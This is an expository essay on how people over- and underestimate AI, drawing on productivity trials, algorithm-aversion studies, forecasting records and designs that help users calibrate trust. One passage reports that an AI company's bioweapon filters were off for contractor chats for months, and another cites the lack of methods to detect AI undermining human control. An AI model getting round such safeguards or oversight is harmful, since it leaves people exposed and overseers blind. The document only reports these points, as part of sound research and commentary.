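*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the study they still believed it had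 cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Experts in economics and machine learning overestimated AI even more, predicting that it would cut the time by 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Fortune that most developers often got useful code from the AI but had to spend a lot of time cleaning it up to fit their projects. Others lost time writing requests or waiting for results. Becker and colleagues limited their conclusion to this setting. Their developers knew their own code extremely well, and the projects had high standards, so an AI could add less than it would for a beginner on a new project.

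The result is also out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks now took 18 per cent less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial, and 4 per cent less for the 47 new developers. Both estimates are uncertain and compatible with no saving. The first ranges from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more, and the second from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

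METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours alone but only 2 with AI. METR says newer models speed developers up materially, but this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

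If the 18 per cent is about right, the time AI saved the ten returning developers had nearly reached the amount they used to believe it saved. A developer who thought in early 2025 that AI saved 20 per cent was wrong by 39 percentage points. If she never changed her mind, she was wrong by only about 2 points a year later, because the tools had improved, even though she had learned nothing.

But beliefs have changed too. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67 per cent less time per task. No trial measured these people, so the size of any gap between their reported and actual speed is unknown. METR saw reasons to doubt the reports. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater rise in the value of their work. METR could inspect public results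 for two of these respondents and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, though the reason may be that they do different work.

Some of the claimed speedup may be real but add little value. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but doesn't matter to the project. Respondents seemed to recognise this, since their median estimates of the increase in value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

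### Misjudging oneself

People who work with an AI can also overestimate how good the result is. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the admission test for US law schools. According to a summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), they scored about 3 points higher than a baseline for people without AI but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. A second study had 452 participants. According to Aalto University, where several of the researchers work, participants were promised extra money for judging their performance accurately, so the overestimate probably wasn't just boasting.

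Without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that this difference between weak and strong performers shrank or disappeared among people using AI. Koch argues from this that AI does not simply exaggerate the effect. He suggests that if a chatbot gives everyone similarly polished answers, strong and weak users will judge themselves by similar-looking work.

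People's predictions of how they will score with an AI's help depend on two beliefs, one about the AI and one about themselves. Suppose an AI solves 14 of 20 logic problems. One user knows this but expects to correct 4 of its 6 mistakes, for a score of 18. She corrects only 1 and scores 15. A second user judges her own logic skills accurately but thinks the AI solves 18. She copies its answers, expecting to score 18, and scores 14. Only the second user overtrusts the AI, while the first overestimates herself, but expected and actual scores alone don't show which mistake a user made.

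The two users need different information. Learning the AI's actual success rate would correct the second user's mistake but wouldn't help the first, who needs to know how many of the AI's errors she misses. The exam experiments of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that many people are like her, since participants who overruled the AI did slightly worse than they would have by keeping its answer.

Overestimating oneself can lead to undertrust in AI. If the stakes are the same either way, a user should give a task to the AI when it is more likely than she is to succeed. Suppose she knows that the AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Her own success rate is 60 per cent, but she believes it is 90, so she does the task herself. Koch cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely too little on AI.

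People can also misjudge what they could do without the AI. Koch describes a field experiment with 994 students, in which those who practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group during practice but 17 per cent worse on a later test without the chatbot. A student who judged her own ability by her practice results would have badly overestimated it, even if every answer the chatbot gave her was correct.

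However, using AI doesn't always make people overestimate themselves. In an experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared predicted and actual scores on a final test worth six points. All five groups did better than they had predicted, by 0.53 points among those who had used an ordinary AI assistant and 0.93 among those who had used none. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant. People may be more modest when predicting a future test than when rating finished work, because they have no polished answer in front of them.

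### Why the errors go unnoticed

The best evidence on why people overestimate AI concerns the wording of its explanations. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations and found that longer ones made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the lens model's terms, length is an irrelevant cue that people treat as relevant. People have long done the same in peer review, where they find longer reviews more persuasive even when the extra words add nothing.

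In the same experiment, people lowered their estimates when a model wrote that it was unsure, so they can use expressions of doubt when they see them. But ordinary explanations rarely included any. If every answer has the same assured tone, readers will probably believe the doubtful ones too readily.

Training may partly explain the tone. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Steyvers and colleagues also suggest that once a model has stated an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. They did not test either idea.

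Errors also go uncorrected because people don't look for them, and users experience an unnoticed error as a success. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to slow down and check when a question is hard. Koch cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically about its output. That finding fits this explanation, but it could also mean that people check less because the AI has usually been right.

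When Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants for accuracy, the participants asked the AI less and got more answers right, so at least some of the carelessness was a choice. But Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked answers up, and Steyvers and colleagues told their trivia group not to look answers up. We therefore don't yet know how much overtrust would disappear if people checked more.

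## When do people underestimate AI?

People who check an AI's work more carefully also see more of its mistakes, which can lead them to underestimate it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a commuter who picks a slow route to work and doesn't dwell on it. If her satnav had made the same mistake, she might have stopped using it.

### After seeing an algorithm err

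Dietvorst and colleagues tested this reaction in five studies with 2,367 people. In three of them, participants predicted how well business students would do from details such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model, far simpler than a modern chatbot, also predicted these outcomes from the same information.

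In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, how 15 of their own had, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether their pay for ten new predictions would depend on the model's accuracy or their own.

The model was the better bet in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in predictions about students, and 90 to 97 per cent larger in predictions about airline passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both human and model perform, 610 saw the model do better. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen both were less likely to bet on the model than those who hadn't seen it perform. In three of the four, this was clearly true even of people who had seen the model do better.

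Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Participants' stated beliefs in the first study are more complicated than that name, which suggests that people underestimated the model. A prediction earned $1 if it fell within 5 percentiles of the student's true position. Judging from the average earnings, 17.8 per cent of the model's predictions and 13.8 per cent of participants' predictions were that close.

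| What participants had seen | Believed success rate of the model | Gap in percentage points | Believed success rate of their own predictions | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 46.5% | +28.7 | 37.0% | +23.2 |
| Their own predictions | 47.6% | +29.8 | 27.2% | +13.4 |
| The model's predictions | 28.2% | +10.4 | 32.7% | +18.9 |
| Both | 36.7% | +18.9 | 31.6% | +17.8 |

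Every group overestimated both the model's performance and their own. Seeing the model make mistakes made people's beliefs about it more accurate. But people who learned how often the model failed, and not how often they failed themselves, came to think it was worse than they were, when it was 4 points better.

People who saw both still believed, on average, that the model was 5 points better, which is close to the truth. But across the five studies, people who had seen the model perform bet on the human forecaster most of the time. Many of them seem to have had a reasonable belief and not acted on it. (They stated their beliefs only after placing their bets and making the ten predictions, so they may have thought differently when they chose.)

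People can also overestimate and underestimate the same model, depending on the question. In the larger airline study, those who saw both perform thought the model's predictions were off by an average of 6.5 places, but the actual average was 4.4. Yet they expected it to get about 16 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6.

Participants thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. These forecasters had no chance to improve, because they got no feedback on the predictions that determined their pay, so the ability to learn wasn't a good reason to forgive their mistakes. Overconfidence also contributed. When a wider margin for error made the predictions easier, people became more confident in themselves but not in the model, and fewer of them chose it.

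People don't seem to start out averse to algorithms. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants who hadn't seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, even when predicting which songs would be popular and who would be attracted to whom. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

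Two 2025 reviews pooled much of the later research. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight aversion to AI, averaging 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years, and it had faded most in judgments of AI's competence. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 82,078 people and found that they favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't seem to need a personal approach. Otherwise, they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations. Some reluctance may not show up in people's choices. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports an experiment in which people took longer to accept advice from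 an algorithm than from a person but accepted it about as often.

None of these averages measures the gap between trust and trustworthiness. Someone who treats AI and people exactly alike undertrusts AI at tasks where it does better than people. The same attitude is overtrust at tasks where AI does worse, and it becomes undertrust if AI overtakes people.

### Judging AI by an old model

The model in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies did not change, so its past errors were a fair guide to its future ones, but AI companies keep replacing their models. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote of a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability". According to Axios' *The three realities of AI*, he argued that many people base their view of AI on a single session with the free version of ChatGPT.

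Karpathy also argued that the most dramatic recent progress was in technical work such as programming, so people who use AI for searching, writing and advice see less of it, even with the best models. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), he gave two reasons why technical work saw the most progress. Developers can train a model on tasks with a clear test of success, such as whether a program runs correctly, but an essay is much harder to score. Businesses also pay more for technical work, so AI companies put more people on it.

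Willison's own example is ChatGPT's voice mode. In April 2026 it ran on a much older and weaker model, though people might expect the AI they can talk with to be the smartest one. When asked how recent its knowledge was, it gave April 2024 as the date.

Whether people underestimate AI depends on the system as well as the task. For example, a user who correctly thinks ChatGPT's voice mode is weak will underestimate the other systems called ChatGPT if she assumes they are all equally weak.

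Many people have no direct experience of AI to generalise from. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. Of these adults, 51 per cent didn't use chatbots, and only 18 per cent were extremely or very confident in their ability to use them. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots had risen from 28 per cent in August 2024 to 44 per cent. These figures don't show that non-users underestimate AI, since people who know chatbots only from the news could just as easily overestimate them. Even paying customers may not see the most capable models, because AI companies usually test and use new models internally before releasing them.

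An accurate belief about an AI can become an underestimate if the AI improves and the belief stays the same. METR's finding that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months implies a tenfold rise in a year. Suppose that a year ago an AI could do half of the tasks that take a person 2 hours, and that it can now do half of those that take 20. Assume again that the chance of a fatal mistake is the same for every hour of human work. The table shows the gaps for a user who was exactly right a year ago and hasn't changed her mind since. It uses a trust threshold of 0.6 and the usual stakes of B = 2 and L = 3.

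| Time the task takes a person | Success rate a year ago, which she still believes | Success rate now | Gap | Average cost of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 0.92 | 0.99 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.62 | 1.35 |
| 10 hours | 0.03 | 0.71 | −0.68 | 0.54 |
| 100 hours | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |

Because of her old belief, she misses out on a good deal of help with medium-length tasks. The belief makes no difference for the shortest tasks, which she already gives to the AI, or the longest, which it still can't do. If she uses the AI only for 15-minute tasks, she will hardly notice that it has improved, and because of selective feedback, she won't find out that it can now do 4-hour tasks. The gaps would be smaller if METR's tasks overstate progress on ordinary work, as Naam argues.

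Karpathy was describing what he saw on social media and did not measure what people believed. An Anthropic report cited by Axios found that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often, but people who succeed early may be more likely to become experienced users. Enthusiasts can also be wrong, like the developers in METR's first trial who thought AI was speeding them up. So a disagreement between heavy and light users doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

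### Forecasts that AI overtook

Forecasts are a better test, because people write down what they expect and others can later compare it with what happened. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had given to four results that AI later achieved.

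| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

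A forecaster who gives something a 9 per cent chance isn't necessarily wrong if it happens, but all four of these things happened. By the superforecasters' figures, the chance of that was about 3 in 100,000 if the results were independent. They clearly weren't independent, since all four depended on how fast AI improved in general, but by the same figures the chance still can't have been more than 2.3 per cent.

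The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

More recent forecasts of AI have also been too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how well AI would do on a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of the problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, according to the institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. That was only 5 problems out of 15, however, and according to a comment on the post,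 earlier models had already solved 3 between them.

The panel also forecast progress on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which only one had been solved. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. The experts' figure for 2027 was 10 per cent, and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

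People underestimated AI in 2026. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had verified it.

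Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as writing that just a week earlier, forecasters had still expected this in 2035. Some forecasts with distant dates had stricter criteria, though. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035 in mid-2026, based on only 17 forecasters, but it required an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Alpöge's work with Claude fits the panel's wording much better than Metaculus' wording.

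Few forecasts include the general public, but the panel's survey of April and May 2026 did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports people's forecasts of METR's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes four times out of five. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began.

| | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
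| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the whole of 2026. But the experts expected only 24 minutes more than the public, so this is weak evidence that ordinary people underestimate AI more than specialists do. The groups disagreed much more about the 8-hour mark. The benchmark-based estimate that Naam criticises would put AI well past 8 hours by September 2026.

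Forecasts that come true early also bias the sample. If someone predicts that AI will do something by 2030, we could learn in 2026 that the forecast was too cautious, but we can't learn that it was too optimistic until 2030. A count made today will therefore include a larger share of underestimates than one made after every deadline has passed. This is less of a problem for the 2022 tournament, because its results include the technologies that fell short of the forecasts.

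A person can also know what AI can do today and still misjudge what it will do next year, so the forecasts are better evidence that people underestimate progress than that they underestimate current systems. The programming and time-horizon forecasts come closest to testing beliefs about current systems, because AI exceeded them within weeks.

Few studies have directly compared the public's beliefs with AI's measured abilities. Dreyfuss and Raux did so for mathematics and found that people clearly underestimated AI only on the harder problems. In the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public were much less accurate than the experts and superforecasters, but that result covers all subjects, not just AI. Most of the public members of the institute's current panel are unusually engaged volunteers from earlier studies, so their forecasts may not be typical of the public.

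### Doubting AI or disliking it

Surveys of attitudes are far more common, and people often read them as evidence that the public underestimates AI. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public. Communications of the ACM reports a wider gap in Pew's research, with 56 per cent of experts compared with 17 per cent of the public.

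A person can expect AI to do harm because she thinks it is very capable. Axios describes a group it calls resisters, who understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. It also reports that a growing number of workers with technical skills fear AI will make them obsolete, which they would have little reason to fear if they thought AI couldn't do their jobs.

The panel's more detailed questions also concern AI's effects on people. For example, 72.7 per cent of experts but only 48.6 per cent of the public expected AI to make people better at solving problems. Someone who thinks AI will solve problems so well that people will lose the skill would give a pessimistic answer. About two-thirds of each group expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

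Dislike of AI affects what a person stands to gain or lose by relying on it, but not necessarily her estimate of its ability. Suppose the garage owner knows that an AI would write a good condolence letter to a customer's family nine times in ten. If the family would be hurt to learn that she hadn't written it herself, a good letter might be worth only 0.2 to her and a bad one −3. Her threshold is then 3/3.2, or about 0.94, which is higher than the AI's success rate of 0.9, so she should write the letter herself even though her gap is zero.

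Patients have similar preferences. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* says that AI diagnoses skin cancer at least as well as people do, but that patients are reluctant to rely on it because they want a personal approach. People can also differ in how much they like the same system. A recruiter who regards ranking job applications as routine may be happy for AI to do it, while the applicants want a person to read theirs.

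Telling people how well an AI performs can separate dislike of it from doubt about its ability. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) re-examined experiments originally interpreted as showing that patients always prefer a human. It found that patients preferred the human when the human and the AI had equally good records, but clearly preferred the AI when the AI's record was better. If the patients believed the records, their preference for an equally good human can't have come from doubts about the AI's ability, and it wasn't strong enough to make them accept worse care.

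Ethical advice is harder to test because people disagree about what counts as a good answer. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports an experiment that tested whether 658 people discount such advice just because an AI wrote it. The researchers first established that AI could give high-quality ethical advice, and in their pilot study people preferred it to a human expert's about 60 per cent of the time. Someone could prefer the AI's advice and still tell a pollster that she wouldn't trust AI with ethical decisions, because she thinks people should make them.

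## Does more information narrow the gap?

Patients preferred an AI once they knew it had the better record, so giving people more information may reduce both overtrust and undertrust. A theorem in decision theory supports this idea, but real trustors often don't meet its conditions.

### The case for free information

In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner can never expect to decide worse by first looking at evidence that is free to obtain. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Torsell finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had proved the result before Good, in a note published much later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

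The proof is short. Let e stand for each result the evidence might show, and let V(a, e) be what the reasoner expects from option a once she has learned e. If she decides now, she has to choose one option for every possible result, so the best she can expect is

max over a of Σ P(e)·V(a, e)

If she looks first, she can choose the best option for each result and expects

Σ P(e)·max over a of V(a, e)

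The second figure can't be lower, because she could still choose the same option whatever the result. It is higher if some possible result would change her choice.

The newcomer turned down every garage in town because she gave each a 0.5 chance of a proper repair. In fact, a third of them succeed 90 per cent of the time and the rest 30 per cent. A neighbour now offers to tell her how his last repair at one of them went. If it went well, her belief about that garage rises to 0.66 and, with the usual stakes and threshold, she hires the mechanic. If it went badly, her belief falls to 0.34 and she stays away.

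| The garage | The neighbour's true report | How often this happens | Gap before | Gap after | Her average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | The repair went well | 30% | −0.40 | −0.24 | +1.5 |
| Good | The repair went badly | 3% | −0.40 | −0.56 | 0 |
| Bad | The repair went well | 20% | +0.20 | +0.36 | −1.5 |
| Bad | The repair went badly | 47% | +0.20 | +0.04 | 0 |

On average she gains 0.15 by asking (0.3 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1.5), as the theorem requires. But in 23 per cent of cases the neighbour's report moves her belief away from the truth, even though he is honest and she reasons perfectly. If a bad garage happened to do a good repair for him, she hires a mechanic she would otherwise have avoided. The preamble to Ramsey's note describes collecting evidence as a gamble, but one that is always worth taking when the evidence is free.

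The averages in the theorem are also calculated from the reasoner's own beliefs. If she believes a third of the garages are good but only a tenth are, she still expects to gain 0.15 by asking. She will actually lose 0.27 on average, because three-quarters of the favorable reports she hears will be about bad garages.

She also has to be free to ignore what she learns. A taxi firm whose rules make it drop any garage after one complaint may do better not to hear complaints, since even a good garage botches one repair in ten. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a similar point about a cautious person who has a range of probabilities instead of a single one and judges each option by its worst expected result. Free information can make her worse off by that standard only if she must act on it.

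Finally, the theorem assumes that her choices don't change the probabilities of the facts they depend on. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that this assumption often fails when people respond to one another, and that more information can then do harm. In Akerlof's used-car market, for example, trade goes well while owners know no more than buyers, but collapses once owners learn how good their cars are.

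Philosophers disagree about what such cases prove. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rejects the unrestricted conclusion as clearly false. The philosopher Wheeler describes the traditional defence that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning. On either account, learning more can leave a trustor worse off, so it makes more sense to ask which of the conditions her situation fails to meet.

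### Information that people can't assess

Good's reasoner knows what every possible report would mean. By contrast, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, that openness often gives the public material it can't interpret. Institutions publish more and more, but readers who can't sort or check the material may end up more confused. She thought deception damaged trust more than secrecy did, and that publishing more did little to prevent deception.

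O'Neill has since argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, which means trusting those who deserve it and not trusting those who don't. She rejects more trust as an aim because people could achieve it by trusting cheats. For example, a campaign that raises everyone's trust in garages by 0.2 helps drivers who undertrust good ones and harms drivers who already overtrust bad ones.

Anthropic's risk reports, which assess the dangers of the company's own models, illustrate her worry. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage led with the company's headline rating. That rating, for the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, had risen from "very low" to "low". The Next Web considered a disclosure in Section 4 more serious. For eleven months, filters meant to stop the models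 from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' chats.

The same episode suggests a reply to O'Neill, because a journalist could find that disclosure only if Anthropic published it. Most people will never read 186 pages, but they can still benefit if a few capable readers do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a good deal that it didn't have to. This assumes, he adds, that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst. The reply is weaker if most journalists repeat the headline rating, as they seem to have done here.

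O'Neill wanted people to have information they could check and question, so she wasn't defending secrecy either. By that standard, a garage helps drivers more by giving them the phone numbers of its last ten customers than by publishing its full accounts.

Another reply is that people would otherwise have to rely on experts' opaque judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Outsiders can reasonably accept an expert's verdict without the evidence when a science is mature, but she argues that relying on opaque judgment in a field this young prevents anyone from developing safety standards. Her argument supports publishing evidence for other researchers to dispute, even if the public can't follow it.

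### Experts who have to explain themselves

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen took O'Neill's criticism further in *Transparency is Surveillance*. Experts often have reasons that only other experts can understand. O'Neill feared that experts who must justify themselves to the public may invent simpler reasons. Nguyen thinks they may also do something worse, which is to take only the actions they can justify to non-experts. He makes a similar argument about communities whose members share an understanding that outsiders lack. He accepts that transparency roots out corruption, but says it also stops experts from using their full skill.

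In Good's terms, watching the trustee changes the trustee. Suppose a town requires mechanics to justify every repair with a measurement that the customer can read. A good mechanic who can hear a worn bearing before any gauge detects it now has to wait for the gauge, and his success rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent. A cheat finds it harder to skip work, and his success rate rises from 30 to 50 per cent.

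| Share of mechanics who are good | Average success rate without the rule | Average success rate with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 50% | 60% |
| Nine tenths | 84% | 77% |

With these figures, the rule helps drivers if fewer than two-thirds of the mechanics are good. It also makes mechanics more alike, so a driver who can't tell them apart will be less wrong about each one. In the town with mostly good mechanics, the rule narrows the gap but makes repairs worse.

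One reply to Nguyen is to publish results instead of reasons. A mechanic doesn't have to explain what he heard if customers can see that nine in ten of his repairs last. But published results can distort his work too, since he can improve his figures by turning away difficult cars. A more promising reply is to have him explain himself to another mechanic. Nguyen criticizes transparency to the public, and an outside expert can understand reasons that the public can't, although the public then has to decide whether to trust that expert.

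### What helps people who use AI

People who use an AI system directly can get information about it with every answer. That information can change how much they trust the system on average, how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, or both. The table compares three hypothetical changes to the AI's display for a user who gains 2 by accepting a right answer and loses 3 by accepting a wrong one.

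| | Right answers she accepts | Wrong answers she accepts | Average result if the AI is right 70% of the time | Average result if it is right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra information | 60% | 50% | 0.39 | −0.42 |
| Persuasive explanations | 80% | 70% | 0.49 | −0.62 |
| The same warning on every answer | 40% | 30% | 0.29 | −0.22 |
| Sources she can check | 65% | 30% | 0.64 | −0.02 |

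The explanations and the warning change only her average trust, so each helps with one AI and does harm with the other. The sources help with both because they lead her to reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones.

An overall accuracy figure affects people's average trust in a model, not their trust in one answer over another, since it is the same for every answer. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach gave people a model's predictions about speed dating and a stated accuracy for the model. People followed the model more when the stated accuracy was higher, but the figure mattered less once they had seen how the model did in practice. Favouring one's own experience is sensible if the published tests were easier than one's own tasks, but it can mislead because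 that experience is usually a small sample.

Explanations seem mostly to raise trust. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

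In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a display that might have encouraged comparison. When GPT-5-mini had low confidence on a question, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation.

| | Accuracy on the low-confidence questions |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | 28.4% |
| AI alone | 37.7% |
| People who saw the AI's two answers | 38.3% |

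The improvement of about 10 points is large, but people ended up only 0.6 points ahead of the AI. They gained 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right and 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the second gain wasn't statistically significant. So the display helped people mainly by getting them to accept correct answers, and did little to help them reject wrong ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of seeing the answers.

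Xu and colleagues report that breaking a question into smaller parts, and giving people the parts on which the AI was least confident, raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on questions that required searching for facts. It didn't raise accuracy on tests of spotting deception. The researchers suspect that the AI divided the conversations in those tests by topic, which didn't help people judge whether the speaker was being deceptive.

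An explanation is most likely to help when it makes an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. On hard mazes, explanations that made it easier to verify the AI's route reduced overtrust. A paragraph defending a legal opinion doesn't make checking easier in this way, because the reader still has to know the law.

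Expressions of uncertainty can help people judge how far to trust each answer. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested them on 404 people in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), using medical questions and answers from an imaginary AI search engine. When the AI wrote in the first person that it was unsure, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. As with wording matched to a model's confidence, the benefit depends on whether the AI expresses doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

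Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model that hedges on everything is no help here. They want a model's wording to reflect how sure it is of each answer, so that "I am confident" would mean it would probably give the same answer if asked again. This is easier than determining whether the answer is true, but it doesn't catch mistakes that a model repeats confidently. Confidence is also an imprecise guide to correctness: in the research they review, when a right answer is compared with a wrong one, the model's confidence is typically higher for the right one 70 to 85 per cent of the time.

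A simulation estimates what would be lost if a model tried to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent simply by refusing to answer when in doubt.

| Chance that confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one | Right answers lost |
| --- | --- |
| 71% | 52% |
| 85% | About 28% |
| 95% or more | Under 5% |

Yona and colleagues argue that a model should give its doubtful answers and mark them as doubtful, but they don't test this approach on users. Some of the research they reviewed used older models such as GPT-4, so the newest models may be better at ranking their answers by how likely they are to be correct.

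Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of doing this with 199 people, who had to either decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overtrust more than explanations alone did, but they mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overtrust most, so a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason to leave them out.

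When the AI is better than its users, even ideal prompts can improve accuracy only to a limited extent. On the full set of questions in the study by Xu and colleagues, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and on only 8.9 per cent of questions were people right and the AI wrong. Perfect choices between human and AI answers could therefore have added about 9 percentage points, while choosing by confidence added 0.4.

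### Documents and labels

People choosing between AI systems can also consult the documentation that companies publish about their models, but it often omits information an expert would want. Stanford CRFM, a research centre, scores AI companies on openness. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI 0 on disclosure of how it acquired training data for o3 and o4-mini, two models from 2025. OpenAI had described the data only in general terms, as coming from the public internet, partners, users and its own trainers.

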